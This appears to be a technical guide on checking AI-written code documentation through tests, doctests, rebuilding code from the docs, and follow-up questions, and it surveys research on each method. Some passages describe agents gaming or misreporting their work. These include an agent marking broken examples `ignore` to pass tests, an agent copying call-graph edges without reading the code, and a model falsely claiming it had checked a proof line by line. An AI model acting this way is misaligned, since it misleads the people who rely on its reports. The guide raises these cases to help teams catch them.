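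But the graph then no longer provides an independent check. An agent with a list of edges can copy them into sentences without opening the files, and every sentence will match the list. Gaps in the graph also carry over to the document. If the static graph of the job runner is missing an edge to `send_email`, the agent might write that nothing calls that function, and a check against the same graph would not catch the error.

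If the team withholds the call graph from the agent, a match between the graph and the path the agent describes is better evidence that the agent followed the calls itself. The agent may still have guessed an obvious edge, and an agent with shell access can generate the graph by running PyCG. The reading record would show whether it ran PyCG. Without the graph, the first draft will also miss more steps, which somebody then has to correct.

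For most teams, it is best to give the agent the static graph and withhold the traces. The agent still gets most of the help the graphs could provide, and the team can check its work against evidence it hasn't seen, including calls that static analysis tends to miss. The team should also withhold the inputs used for tracing, because an agent that can run the program could use them to reproduce the traces. To find out how well an agent follows code unaided, the team can withhold both graphs for a few randomly chosen parts of the repository and compare the pages about those parts with the rest.

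## Testing the document against the running code

Running the program shows how many times `run` tries a job before putting it in the dead-letter store, whereas a call graph can show only that `run` may put it there. A team can test a document by running its examples, turning its claims into tests, or having a model rebuild the code from the document alone and checking whether the result works.

### Examples that run

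Python's *doctest* finds text that looks like an interactive Python session, runs it, and checks that the output is exactly as shown. A line that begins with the prompt `>>>` starts an example, and the next line gives the expected output. Suppose the agent adds this to its page about the job runner:

```text
The wait doubles after each failure.

>>> backoff(0)
5
>>> backoff(1)
10
```

Both examples pass, although the sentence above them is false. PyMOTW's *doctest*, a tutorial on the module, explains that the program ignores the text between examples. Doubling would also give the first two waits, so these examples could not expose the error. If the agent had worked out a third example from its own sentence, it would have written 20 for `backoff(2)`, and the test would have failed. If it had run the function and pasted in the answer, 15, the test would have passed, but the example would have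 contradicted the sentence.

An agent with a shell can run every example before writing it down, so the examples can easily pass on the day they are written. They become more useful later, because they fail when somebody changes the code without updating the document.

Rust's documentation tool, rustdoc, also tests the examples in a page, but an author can label an example to change how the tool treats it. Rust's *Examples*, a guide for people who write the language's documentation, lists the labels:

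| Label | What rustdoc does |
|---|---|
| `no_run` | Compiles the example but doesn't run it |
| `compile_fail` | Expects the example not to compile |
| `should_panic` | Runs the example and expects it to stop with an error |
| `ignore` | Neither builds nor tests the example |

A report that all examples passed may therefore include some that never ran. An agent told to make the tests pass could label a broken example `ignore`, which an older official Rust chapter, *Documentation tests*, describes as "almost never what you want". A reviewer should count the examples that ran and ask for a reason for each one that didn't.

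Examples also tend to show the normal case, so claims about failures need separate tests. Few authors would print a session in which a job fails three times, because the session would take 30 seconds to run and need a job that always fails.

### From a claim to a test

1. Find the *precondition*, the situation in which the claim applies.
2. Find the *action*, usually a call to one function.
3. Find the *expected result*. It has to be something a program can observe, such as a return value, an error, a stored record or a number of calls.
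4. Write code that sets up the precondition, performs the action and compares the outcome with the expected result.
5. Run the test at the documented commit.

*Automated Test Generation from Program Documentation Encoded in Code Comments* (Denaro and Gugliemo, 2025) gives the example of a Java method that adds a gift to a drawer and, according to its comment, returns "false if the drawer already contains the gift, true otherwise". These are two claims with different preconditions. The comment also requires a positive size limit, so a test with a limit of zero would be invalid. A test of the first claim puts the gift in the drawer, calls the method with a limit of 153 and checks that it returns false. The test fails because the method always returns true.

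For the job runner, suppose a corrected page states: "A job that hits a `TransientError` every time gets three attempts, followed by waits of 5, 10 and 15 seconds. It then goes into the dead-letter store, and `run` returns without an error." The test needs a handler that always fails:

```python
def test_transient_error_every_time(monkeypatch):
    calls, waits, stored = [], [], []

    def handler(job):
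        calls.append(job)
        raise TransientError()

    monkeypatch.setattr(worker, "dispatch", handler)
    monkeypatch.setattr(worker, "sleep", waits.append)
    monkeypatch.setattr(worker.dead_letter, "put", stored.append)

    worker.run("job-1")        # any exception here fails the test

    assert len(calls) == 3
    assert waits == [5, 10, 15]
    assert stored == ["job-1"]
```

`monkeypatch`, a feature of the testing tool pytest, replaces a function until the test ends. Here it replaces three functions with ones that record how `run` called them, and the test passes.

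The four claims in the agent's original sentence lead to different tests, and all of them fail:

| Claim | Precondition | Expected result | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failed job is retried | The handler raises a `ValueError` | More than one call | One call |
| There are three retries | The handler always raises a `TransientError` | Four calls | Three calls |
| The backoff is exponential | The same | Each wait is the same multiple of the one before | 5, 10, 15 |
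| The last error is raised | The same | `run` raises a `TransientError` | `run` returns normally |

Each claim should have its own test, because a test stops at its first failed comparison and doesn't check any claims after it. The test of the backoff claim also needs at least three recorded waits.

Vague claims are harder to disprove, so testing them proves little. For example, "The job runner retries with backoff" is compatible with any number of retries and any growing wait. *Doc2OracLL* (2024) examined which parts of Java comments help a language model write the expected result of a test, and found that comments helped when they clearly stated a method's purpose or expected behaviour. A test writer who can't work out an expected result should report that rather than guess, since engineers reading the page will have the same difficulty.

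### Keeping the test writer away from the code

The test has to be based on the document, and whoever writes the test shouldn't have seen the code. Otherwise they may copy what the code does into the expected result, and the test will pass even if the document is wrong.

EvoSuite, a widely used test generator for Java, is designed to copy in this way. It searches for inputs that exercise as much of the code as possible and records whatever the program returns as the expected result. The resulting tests help developers notice later changes in behaviour, but they can't show that the current behaviour is wrong. In Denaro and Gugliemo's example, the method should give an error if there is no gift, according to its comment. When EvoSuite tried that case, the method returned true, so EvoSuite wrote a test that expects true. In 30 repetitions it never tried a gift that was already in the drawer,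 because the method has no separate line of code for that case.

A language model can make the same mistake less visibly. If it has both the false sentence and `worker.py` in its context, it may write `len(calls) == 3` because the loop makes three calls, and the test will pass even though the claim of three retries is false.

Withholding the code doesn't remove errors that the agent and the test writer share. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) warn that when a language model writes a program to solve a programming problem, tests and specifications from the same model often confirm its errors. In one problem, a solution had to select at least as many black balls as white ones. The model's program always selected equal numbers, and its separately generated specification contained the same mistake, so the wrong program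 passed. Different models also share such errors.

In documentation, the agent and the test writer are most likely to share an error by misunderstanding a phrase in the same way. The agent wrote "retried three times" when it meant three attempts, and a test writer may also take the phrase to mean three attempts. To check for this, a team can have a person and a model from another company each write down the expected result before anyone runs the test. If one expects three calls and the other expects four, the sentence needs rewriting, whatever the code does.

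The writer needs some information about the code, because a test must import functions by name. For the job runner, a list of `run`, `dispatch`, `sleep` and `dead_letter.put`, with their parameters, is enough. The list should leave out function bodies, comments and existing tests.

### How well automatic checks have worked

Programs that turn comments into tests predate large language models. Toradocu translated Java comments about errors into conditions that a test could check, and its successor, Jdoctor, also translated comments about parameters and return values. Both relied on the fixed format of Java comments, in which tags such as `@param`, `@throws` and `@return` mark each kind of statement.

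Denaro and Gugliemo's tool, JuDoT, takes the conditions that Jdoctor translates from code comments. It searches for inputs that meet each precondition, preferring those that break what the comment promises. They ran it on 118 classes from six open-source projects. It tested 586 of the 775 promises Jdoctor had extracted and reported 107 violations, 31 more than EvoSuite found when the researchers added the same conditions to its tests. They inspected the violations by hand and found that only 45 were real. In the other 62, the code did what the comment promised, and Jdoctor had usually mistranslated the comment. Current language models probably translate better, but a failed test still doesn't prove a claim false until somebody has compared the test with the sentence it came from.

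*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) works in the opposite direction, using EvoSuite to generate tests that record what the code does and then asking a language model whether each recorded result agrees with the documentation. The model receives the comment and the test but not the code. For example, a method should return "line" as the package name in "line.separator", but a faulty version returns "ine". EvoSuite records "ine" in the test, and the model should flag the mismatch with the comment.

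Metamon asks about each recorded result five times, and five more times about its opposite ("the result is not 'ine'"). An answer counts +1 if it supports the recorded behaviour, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if the model finds the question undecidable:

score = sum of the ten answers / 10

A negative score flags an inconsistency. With only the original question, a low score was no better than chance at finding faulty results. Also asking about the opposite made the score much better at finding them.

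Lee and colleagues tested the system on 9,482 comment-test pairs from five Java projects. They inserted small faults into the code so that the recorded result was wrong in half of the pairs. Precision was 0.72 and recall was 0.48, so the system missed just over half of the inconsistencies. Flagging only scores of −0.4 or lower raised precision to 0.93 and cut recall to 0.20.

Precision would be lower on ordinary documentation, where far fewer than half of the comments are likely to be wrong. The published figures imply that Metamon flagged about 18% of the consistent pairs. If 5% of a project's comments were inconsistent and Metamon's error rates stayed the same, only about 12% of its flags would be correct, or 40% with the stricter threshold.

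The model was GPT-3.5, which current models far surpass. Of 21 faulty results that Metamon confidently accepted, Lee and colleagues attribute 16 to poor reasoning, such as treating one half as less than one third. But most pairs scored exactly zero, either because the model judged them undecidable or because its answers cancelled out. This may be partly because the comments lack detail, which a better model can't supply. The experiment also left out tests that expect an error, so it gives no evidence about claims such as "then the last error is raised".

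While these tools all deal with comments on single methods, *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) checks documents about a whole repository, such as README files and installation guides. It compares texts rather than deriving tests from claims. After each commit, one agent looks for contradictions between the documents and the code, and a second compares the documents with outside facts, for instance by fetching a link or querying a package registry. A model then discards the alerts that seem wrong.

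READU raised 325 alerts on 6,000 commits from six projects, including Linux and Spring Boot. Of these, 244 were real errors, a precision of 75%. In one, a README described a fixed setting of 30 steps for generating images, while the program's default was 9. Of the 81 false alarms, 32 concerned plausible errors that predated the commit under review. Someone checking a newly written document would want to know about those too, and if all 32 were real, precision for that purpose would be 85%.

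Baek and colleagues don't report READU's recall because they had no complete list of the errors. But two other agents they ran on the same commits found 78 errors that READU missed, 23 of them typos or formatting slips. READU's recall on these commits was therefore at most about 76%, and may have been much lower.

One of the two, a general coding agent called Mini-SWE-agent, was good at finding commands that fail when run. Of the 34 errors that only it found, 22 were invalid usage instructions. So comparing a document with the code doesn't replace following the document's instructions. For installation steps, the simplest test is to follow them on a clean machine.

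### Rebuilding the code from the document

Tests derived from a document's claims can't reveal what the document omits. If a page never mentions the dead-letter store, none of these tests will check it. Rebuilding a function from its documentation exposes such gaps, because whoever rebuilds it has to guess the missing behaviour.

To evaluate their documentation system, MemDocAgent, Bae and colleagues took 564 Python functions that had tests and removed the body of each, keeping its *signature* (its name and parameters). A model then wrote a new body from the signature and the documentation, and the researchers put it into the repository and ran the tests. Their main measure, *Pass@k*, is the share of functions for which at least one of k attempts passes.

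With documentation that MemDocAgent wrote using Qwen3-Coder, Pass@1 was 0.461 and Pass@3 was 0.467. Two more attempts barely helped, either because the documentation still lacked the same information or because the attempts were nearly identical. Documentation from every system compared did better than the signature alone. Some of it also did better than the docstrings the projects' developers wrote, which Bae and colleagues attribute to the generated text being more detailed.

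A text that restates a function line by line would score very well on this measure, although it would save a reader no time. A team that uses the measure should therefore limit the document's length and forbid quoting the code. The measure also misses errors in behavior that the tests don't cover. For example, if no test makes a job fail three times, a rebuilt `run` that wrongly raises the last error will pass.

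Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026), in *The Code of Theseus*, tried this with whole libraries. A language model wrote three documents about each repository: a statement of what its users want, a list of requirements and a description of the architecture. A coding agent then rebuilt 29 Python libraries from scratch, each at most about 8,000 lines long, using either the first document alone or all three. In both conditions, it also received 30% of the tests and the names of the modules, classes and functions that the tests import. The researchers graded the rebuilt libraries with the remaining 70% of the tests.

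| Measure | Intent only | All three documents |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests passed | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| Module F1 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The difference in tests passed is 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to +5.8, so the extra documents may have made no difference to behaviour. *Module F1* compares the rebuilt modules with the original ones, leaving out those the agent had already been told to create. It combines precision and recall into one figure:

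F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This measure improved significantly, mainly because the agent recreated more of the original modules. The comparison covers 24 libraries because the list of names already included every module in the other five.

A document can therefore describe how a program is divided up without including enough detail to reproduce what the program does. This is unsurprising here, because the model that wrote the documents had a dependency graph and files such as the README, but not the full source code. A page based on these could record that `worker.py` uses `retry.py` for its waits and `config.py` for its settings. An agent could recreate all three files from that page and earn a perfect module score, but it would have to guess the number of attempts and the formula for the wait.

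The experiment doesn't rule out that requirements and architecture can help with behaviour. In 69% of the runs the agent reached its limit of 1,000 steps, and on average it passed only about half of the tests it could see. It may have run out of steps before better information could help. Documents written from the full source might also have helped more.

If the rebuilding model saw a library in training, it can write working code from a poor document, so memory could inflate any measure of this kind. Sas and colleagues kept copies of the libraries out of the agent's reach and argue that recall cancels out, since the same agent rebuilds the same library in both conditions. That argument supports the difference between the conditions better than it supports the pass rates, and even the difference is reliable only if the longer documents don't help the agent recognise the library. A team can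 estimate the effect by also having the model rebuild the code from names and signatures alone, and then counting only the improvement over that result as evidence about the document.

A stricter control is to edit the code before the agent documents it, as in the test of citations. A model that relies on memory or convention will probably rebuild the original behaviour rather than the edited one.

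### Claims that running the code can't settle

Running the code can't confirm why it was designed a certain way. A test can confirm that the waits grow by five seconds each time, but not that the developers chose this "to avoid holding up a worker for long". Evidence for a reason comes from commit messages, design notes, discussions or somebody's memory. If the agent has no such source, it has inferred the reason from the code, and the page should label it as a guess or leave it out.

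Claims about intended use have the same problem. The code may run well for a purpose that its developers advise against, and a test result won't show that "this module is for internal use only". Sas and colleagues had a model grade the generated statements of intent by whether the code supported them, since the original intent can't be recovered from the code.

*Performance under load* can at least be measured, but not by the kind of test described above, since the test for the retry example replaces `sleep` and handles only one job. A claim such as "the job runner handles a thousand jobs a second" depends on the machine, the jobs and whatever else is running, so a load test confirms it for one setup only. Sas and colleagues point out that dependency graphs and build files rarely specify targets for performance or security. Their model judge rated requirements of this kind between 1.77 and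 2.52 out of 5, depending on the system that wrote them, and requirements about behaviour between 2.88 and 3.75.

Running the code can refute a claim with "always" or "never", but can't prove it. For example, one run that raises a `ValueError` refutes "`run` never raises a `ValueError`", but the claim could still be false after any number of runs that don't raise one.

Many sentences mix a claim about behaviour with a claim about the reason for it. In "Failed jobs go into a dead-letter store so that staff can inspect them", a test can check where the jobs go, but confirming why they go there takes a person or a written source. The agent should split such sentences before anyone tests them. Otherwise, a passing test will seem to confirm the reason as well as the behaviour.

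### When the document and the code disagree

A failed test may mean that the document is wrong, the code is wrong, or the test misstates the claim. JuDoT's 62 false alarms are a good reason to check the test first.

When the document and the running code disagree, which one is wrong depends on what the document is for. An agent's description of the code at a commit is wrong if that code does something else, even if the code also has a bug. A specification that people wrote before the code, or a promise to users, can be right when the code is wrong.

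When the document and the code disagree, the automatic checks don't determine which is wrong. In the faulty pairs that Lee and colleagues created, the code is always wrong because they inserted the faults there. READU normally repairs the document when it finds a contradiction. Faced with the same disagreement, a team following Lee and colleagues would change the code, while a team following READU would usually change the document.

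When a document and the code disagree, the project's history is often the best evidence of which is wrong. Suppose a team's handbook states that `run` raises the last error, but a commit called "Store exhausted jobs" removed the line that raised it. The developers evidently meant to change the behaviour, so the handbook is out of date. If the line disappeared in a commit meant to change only the layout, the code is probably wrong. The callers of `run` matter too, because if one of them still waits for that error before it sends an alert, correcting only the handbook will leave the alert broken.

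Sometimes only the maintainers can decide whether a gap in the documentation needs fixing. Denaro and Gugliemo reported 26 of their real violations to two projects. The developers of Apache Commons Collections had already fixed one, fixed two more and planned to fix another four, but hadn't replied about the other 11. The developers of Google's Guava had already fixed two but declined to act on six because they considered the gaps acceptable. Baek and colleagues sent 66 documentation errors to six projects, and maintainers confirmed 44. Three of the projects had not responded.

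An agent that has to make a failing test pass can change the sentence, the test or the code. A team should let it edit only the sentence and have it report any suspected bug separately. The report is necessary because an accurate description of a bug passes every test. An agent documenting the faulty package-name method could truthfully write that the method returns the name without its first letter, and a reader might assume this is the intended behaviour.

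## What the tests show about understanding

Even if an agent's page about the job runner passes every test in the last section, that doesn't show whether the agent would answer the next question correctly. Under the working definition in the first section, an agent understands the code if it correctly states what the code does in particular cases. Some researchers think this definition is too weak, and others think that training on text can't produce understanding at all. Who is right affects what a team can conclude when an agent passes.

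### Three accounts of understanding

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) hold a strict version of the performance account. They think a model that truly understands a program should predict its output for every input, and that rewriting the program without changing its behaviour should not affect the model's predictions.

The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic reply in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores a sensible response for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any test of that length by looking up the answers. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many possible conversations, but a model may well have memorised the answers to a published benchmark.

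Another view is that understanding requires an internal model of what the program does. An agent with such a model would track something like the value of `attempt` as it followed the loop, instead of jumping from the word "retry" to a familiar description. That would explain why its answers carry over to new cases. The best reply is that people trust a colleague's explanation of a codebase without examining her brain. If two agents answered every question equally well, a team would have no practical reason to care which one had the better internal model.

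Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained on text alone can't learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to achieve, and text contains only the expressions. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people using it. When a bear attacks the other person and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected those words with anything. Bender and Koller apply the same argument to code, saying it would be unfair to expect a model trained only on Java code, with no compiler and no sample inputs and outputs, to work out what a program prints.

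Real repositories contain sample inputs and outputs in their tests. The line `assert backoff(0) == 5` is text, but it also gives the expected output of `backoff` for the input 0. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some of Java's meaning from tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They count this as partial *grounding*, meaning contact with something beyond the text.

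Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, examined mathematically how much a learner could learn from such assertions. The learner can check whether two expressions are equal in a given context, and must work out which expressions mean the same. They prove that this is possible if each expression has the same value in every context, as `2 + 3` does. If values depend on context, as the value of `attempt` does in `run`, there are languages for which no program can do it. This is a worst-case result about identifying every equivalence correctly. It doesn't rule out a model that is right about most ordinary Python, and a documentation agent has to be right about only one repository.

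The argument also applies less well to current models, because many developers now train them on more than text. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 partly by running programs the model wrote and rewarding those that passed tests. An agent with a shell can also run the code it documents. The results still reach the model as text, so Bender and Koller might not accept this as full grounding, but text captures a program's behaviour much better than it captures the bear in their example.

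### Predicting outputs after harmless edits

Most evidence on the performance account comes from asking models what a program will return. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) does this with 800 short Python functions. GPT-4 predicted 81% of the outputs when it reasoned step by step. By late 2025 the best models reached 99%, so the original benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers have started changing the programs to see whether models still answer correctly.

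One kind of change keeps the program's behaviour the same. For example, this version of `run` does exactly what the original does:

```python
def run(job):
    n = 0
    while n < MAX_ATTEMPTS:
        try:
            return dispatch(job)
        except TransientError:
            sleep(backoff(n))
        n += 1
    dead_letter.put(job)
```

*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) used five such edits: renaming variables, mirroring comparisons (`n % 2 == 0` became `0 == n % 2`), swapping the branches of `if` statements, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and moving the last iterations of a loop outside it.

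The first version of the study covered six small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. Their average scores barely changed when the programs were edited, but which programs they got right changed a lot. On a set of programming-contest problems, Qwen2.5-Coder was right about 62% of the original programs and between 55% and 62% of the programs after each kind of edit, but it was right about at least one version of 93% of them. For almost a third of the programs, it got the original wrong and an equivalent version right. A few of these cases may be luck, since the model had several tries at each program, although the researchers kept the randomness of the output low.

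The current version covers nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and reports drops of up to 70% for the top proprietary models. That maximum may not be typical, and Spiess and colleagues found a much smaller drop for GPT-5.2.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had experts read the explanations behind the correct predictions. Among the small models, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning ranged from 13% for Qwen2.5-Coder to 61% for Llama 3.2. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 reasoned best, but not perfectly. For a program that computes the largest product of any group of numbers from −4, −5 and −4, GPT-5.2 answered 80, then calculated in its explanation that all three multiply to −80. It gave the right answer, 20, after the researchers told it the first answer was wrong. *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports a similar problem in security reviews, where models often reached the correct verdict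 by flawed reasoning.

Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models, changing the inputs as well as the code. They generated ten new inputs for each of 684 CRUXEval programs. In separate experiments, they restructured the code or replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant ones. The results for the three strongest models were as follows.

| Model | Original | New inputs | All ten new inputs right | Restructured code | Renamed variables |
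|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro comes close to meeting the strict standard on these programs, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only match surface patterns. GPT-5.2 does much worse. It reached 99% only on the benchmark exactly as published. Four different changes each reduced its score to between 75% and 80%, including a change to the prompt that kept the original code and inputs (76%). These drops would be expected if the model had memorised many of the published answers. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano generalises better because of how OpenAI made it, though they have no inside information.

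The comparison may also be unfair to GPT-5.2. Spiess and colleagues kept the default settings, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, gives the model's default reasoning setting as "none". Their prompt also told the models to output only the answer. GPT-5.2 was therefore probably answering without working through the code. More reasoning might not fully solve the problem, however. In *Capture the Flags* (2026), which gave agents rewritten versions of security puzzles, a higher reasoning setting usually made little difference, though it helped GPT somewhat.

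GPT-5.2 gets all ten new inputs right for 56% of programs. If its errors were spread evenly across programs, that figure would be only about 10% (0.796¹⁰), so it follows some programs reliably and others badly. Several correct answers about one function are therefore good evidence that an agent understands that function, but weaker evidence that it understands the next one.

Sensitivity to names doesn't by itself disprove understanding, since people have it too. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2019) found that programmers take longer to understand code with shorter identifiers. But a careful programmer who slows down should still reach the same answer. The CRUXEval programs are also all small and self-contained, so these results are weak evidence about the ability to follow a claim across a repository.

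### Errors that a model considers only when asked

Some of the new inputs made the programs raise an error. CRUXEval's standard prompt contains an instruction to give an output but nothing about errors. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right error in 14.8% of these cases. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction to report any error, along with an example, its score rose to 80.6%. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 48.6% to 98.2%, and GPT-5 Nano's from 72.0% to 88.5%.

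So the models could usually identify the error, but often didn't consider it until the prompt mentioned errors. The agent in the retry example may have failed in the same way when it left out what happens to a job with malformed data. Prompting can also cause new mistakes. After Spiess and colleagues added instructions about both errors and data types, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted errors in about 4% of the ordinary cases it had previously got right.

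### Defects that were read but not noticed

In an appendix, Smyth and colleagues look at how an agent can read all the evidence for a planted fault and still not report it. In their example, they gave a model only the file containing a faulty mathematical proof and asked whether it was ready to sign off. The faulty step used a weaker condition than the standard argument needs. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the step with the correct, stronger condition and didn't mention the change. It had nothing to report because its version of the argument was valid.

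The faulty step was also the only one in the file without a justification, and a reader can see that the justification is missing without knowing any mathematics. But in these runs the agent reported that every step had a justification and that it had checked the proof line by line.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was written, but they offer this only as an interpretation. The appendix doesn't give the number of runs. In a full review, an agent might also notice a fault and then lose track of it before writing the report.

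A model can take the same shortcut with code. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model asked to predict the output of a Java program with a method called `binomialCoefficient`. The model recognised the name and applied the textbook formula. The answer was correct, but it would have been wrong if the method had contained a bug. In the retry example, an agent that wrote "the last error is raised" despite having `dead_letter.put(job)` in its context might have taken the same shortcut.

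### Looking for program state inside a model

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) looked for the internal model that the second account requires. They trained a small language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but the training text never showed the robot's state in between.

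They then trained a *probe*, a small separate classifier, to read facts such as the robot's direction from the language model's internal values while it wrote a program. The probe became more accurate as the language model got better at writing correct programs during training.

The probe may have learned the task itself. If the model's internal values only record which commands it has written, a probe trained on enough examples could still work out that "turn left" changes the robot's direction. The probe would then be simulating the robot, and its success would show nothing about the model.

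To test whether the probe was doing the simulation itself, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the model's internal values but changed what the commands meant, so a command for turning might now mean something else. They calculated the robot's states under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict them. A probe that did the simulation itself should have learned either set of meanings about equally well. The new probes did worse, so the internal values must have contained some information about the original meanings.

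This is good evidence that predicting text can produce some representation of what a program does. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller outright, because the grids before and after each program are a form of partial grounding that they allow. The language was also tiny, and a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Nobody has shown, by examining a model's internal states, that a commercial documentation agent tracks the number of attempts in a retry loop, and users of closed models can't run such a probe.

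*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gives models rules that change the meanings of familiar symbols, such as using `+` for subtraction. A model that relies on the usual meanings will get these tasks wrong. A team can use the same approach without examining a model's internals.

### How researchers test human programmers

Researchers who study human programmers can't observe comprehension directly either. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2023) reviews 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. Participants had to answer questions about code, predict its output, find faults or change it, and researchers measured things like correctness and time. The designs vary so much that their results are often hard to compare, so there is no standard human test of code comprehension that a team could give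 to an agent.

Teachers have a related problem, because a student who submits a working program may not understand it. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021), Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen asked students on an introductory course about the structure and execution of programs they had just submitted. A third of them struggled to answer. Answering well was more closely related to later success on the course than submitting a correct program was.

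Tests for people can be short because people misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways, and examiners choose questions that expose those misunderstandings. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that such tests don't work for a model that misunderstands in other ways, because it could pass without understanding the material. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

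"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had correctly defined. On a scale where 0 means no errors and 1 means doing no better than chance, they scored 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for producing and editing them. Guessing would get half the recognition answers right, so 0.55 means that a little over a quarter of those answers were wrong. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

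These models are old now, and none of the concepts concerned code. The contrast with people may also be too weak to support the argument, since many students can recite a definition they can't apply. But the practical lesson still holds for documentation. A reviewer should ask about the code rather than the concept, because an agent that can explain the difference between linear and exponential backoff may still call `5 * (attempt + 1)` exponential.

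### Follow-up questions for a documenting agent

Questions about students' own programs are a good model for questions to an agent about a page it has written. The most useful ones ask for an output, for the effect of changing a line, or for the errors that can occur. They should have answers that a person can check by running the code, and the names in the code shouldn't give the answers away. Here are some for the retry example:

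| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| A job hits a `TransientError` once, then `dispatch` returns "sent". What does `run` return, and how long does it sleep? | It sleeps for 5 seconds and returns "sent". |
| What happens to a job if `MAX_ATTEMPTS` is 0? | It goes into the dead-letter store without a single attempt. |
| Somebody deletes the word `return` before `dispatch(job)`. What happens to a job that succeeds? | It runs three times without waiting, then goes into the dead-letter store. |
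| Somebody indents the last line so that it is inside the loop. What happens to a job that fails once with a `TransientError` and then succeeds? | It succeeds, but a copy is also in the dead-letter store. |
| Can a `TransientError` ever leave `run`? | Yes, if `dead_letter.put` raises one, because that line is outside the `try` block. |
| Can a caller tell from the return value that a job was stored? | Only if a successful job never returns `None`, because `run` returns `None` after storing a job. |

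A guess based on convention would do badly on most of these. For instance, if the jobs send emails, deleting `return` would make the code send every email three times. Someone who knows only that the code retries failed jobs would probably say that the deletion just loses the result.

A strong current model could probably answer all six questions if given the ten lines. The questions mainly test whether the agent had the right lines and used them. An agent is much less certain to do both in a real repository, where the lines are scattered over many files.

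How the team asks matters as well:

1. Write the questions and work out the answers by running the code before asking the agent.
2. Ask in the session that produced the page, with the agent's tools switched off. Otherwise the agent can open the files or run the code for the first time when it gets the question.
3. Let the agent reason before it answers.
4. Start with an open question, such as "How can a call to `run` end?", and only then ask about errors directly. If the agent mentions errors only in the second answer, it may have overlooked them when writing too.
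5. Put the same questions to a model without the repository, and discard any that it answers correctly.
6. Ask a few of the questions again in a fresh session about a rewritten copy with the same behaviour, to see whether the answers change.

In a long run, an agent may write an accurate page and then fail the second step because the code has since dropped out of its context. If the agent fails, the team can switch its tools back on and ask again. A correct answer then shows that the agent can follow the code, but not that it did so when it wrote the page.

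### What follows from a pass

If the agent answers all six questions correctly with its tools switched off, and an unassisted model gets none of them right, the team can conclude that the agent had the relevant code, or an unusually detailed summary of it, and used it to answer. The team can also expect the agent to do well on similar questions about `run`, because correct answers tend to cluster by program. This holds whichever account of understanding is right, because it concerns only what the agent can do.

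Correct answers don't prove that the page is correct. An agent can write a sentence that ignores errors and then answer a direct question about them correctly, just as GPT-5.2 did far better once the prompt mentioned errors. The answers can still help find such mistakes. If the agent answers that `run` stores a job after the last failure but wrote on the page that `run` raises the error, at least one of those statements is wrong, and checking the code will show which.

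The answers are also weak evidence of whether the agent understands other parts of the repository. An agent that has followed `run` may still have guessed how the payment module works, so each important module needs its own questions. Six questions that would expose a human programmer's misunderstandings may not expose a model's, so questions about unusual cases, such as zero attempts or a failing dead-letter store, are more useful than extra questions about the normal case.

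A team can't use a pass to decide between the performance account and the one that requires an internal model, because an agent with very good shortcuts could give the same six answers as an agent with an internal model. The two agents would probably differ on cases unlike any in their training, so a team with unusual code should choose questions about its least conventional parts.

A failed test can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 scored 14.8% on errors mostly because of the prompt, not because it didn't understand the code. It makes sense to rephrase the question once before deciding that an agent can't follow a function. If the agent then answers correctly, the page still needs checking on that point, because whoever requested the page probably didn't phrase the request as carefully.

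## Combining the checks into a rule for acceptance

Each check catches some false claims and misses others, and running every check on every page would take too much work. A team therefore needs a rule for which checks to run, in what order, and what to do with each result. Without one, reviewers tend to read the first screen and approve the rest unread.

Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), an engineer's account of working with customers, describes one that wanted to modernise a system of 150 modules in COBOL, an old business programming language. The customer's experts chose a module they considered "fairly isolated", with ten related copybooks (files of shared definitions). In five minutes, an agent wrote more than 2,500 words about the module. When the engineer asked the experts whether this was what they had expected, they were silent until someone said that it looked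 good at first glance.

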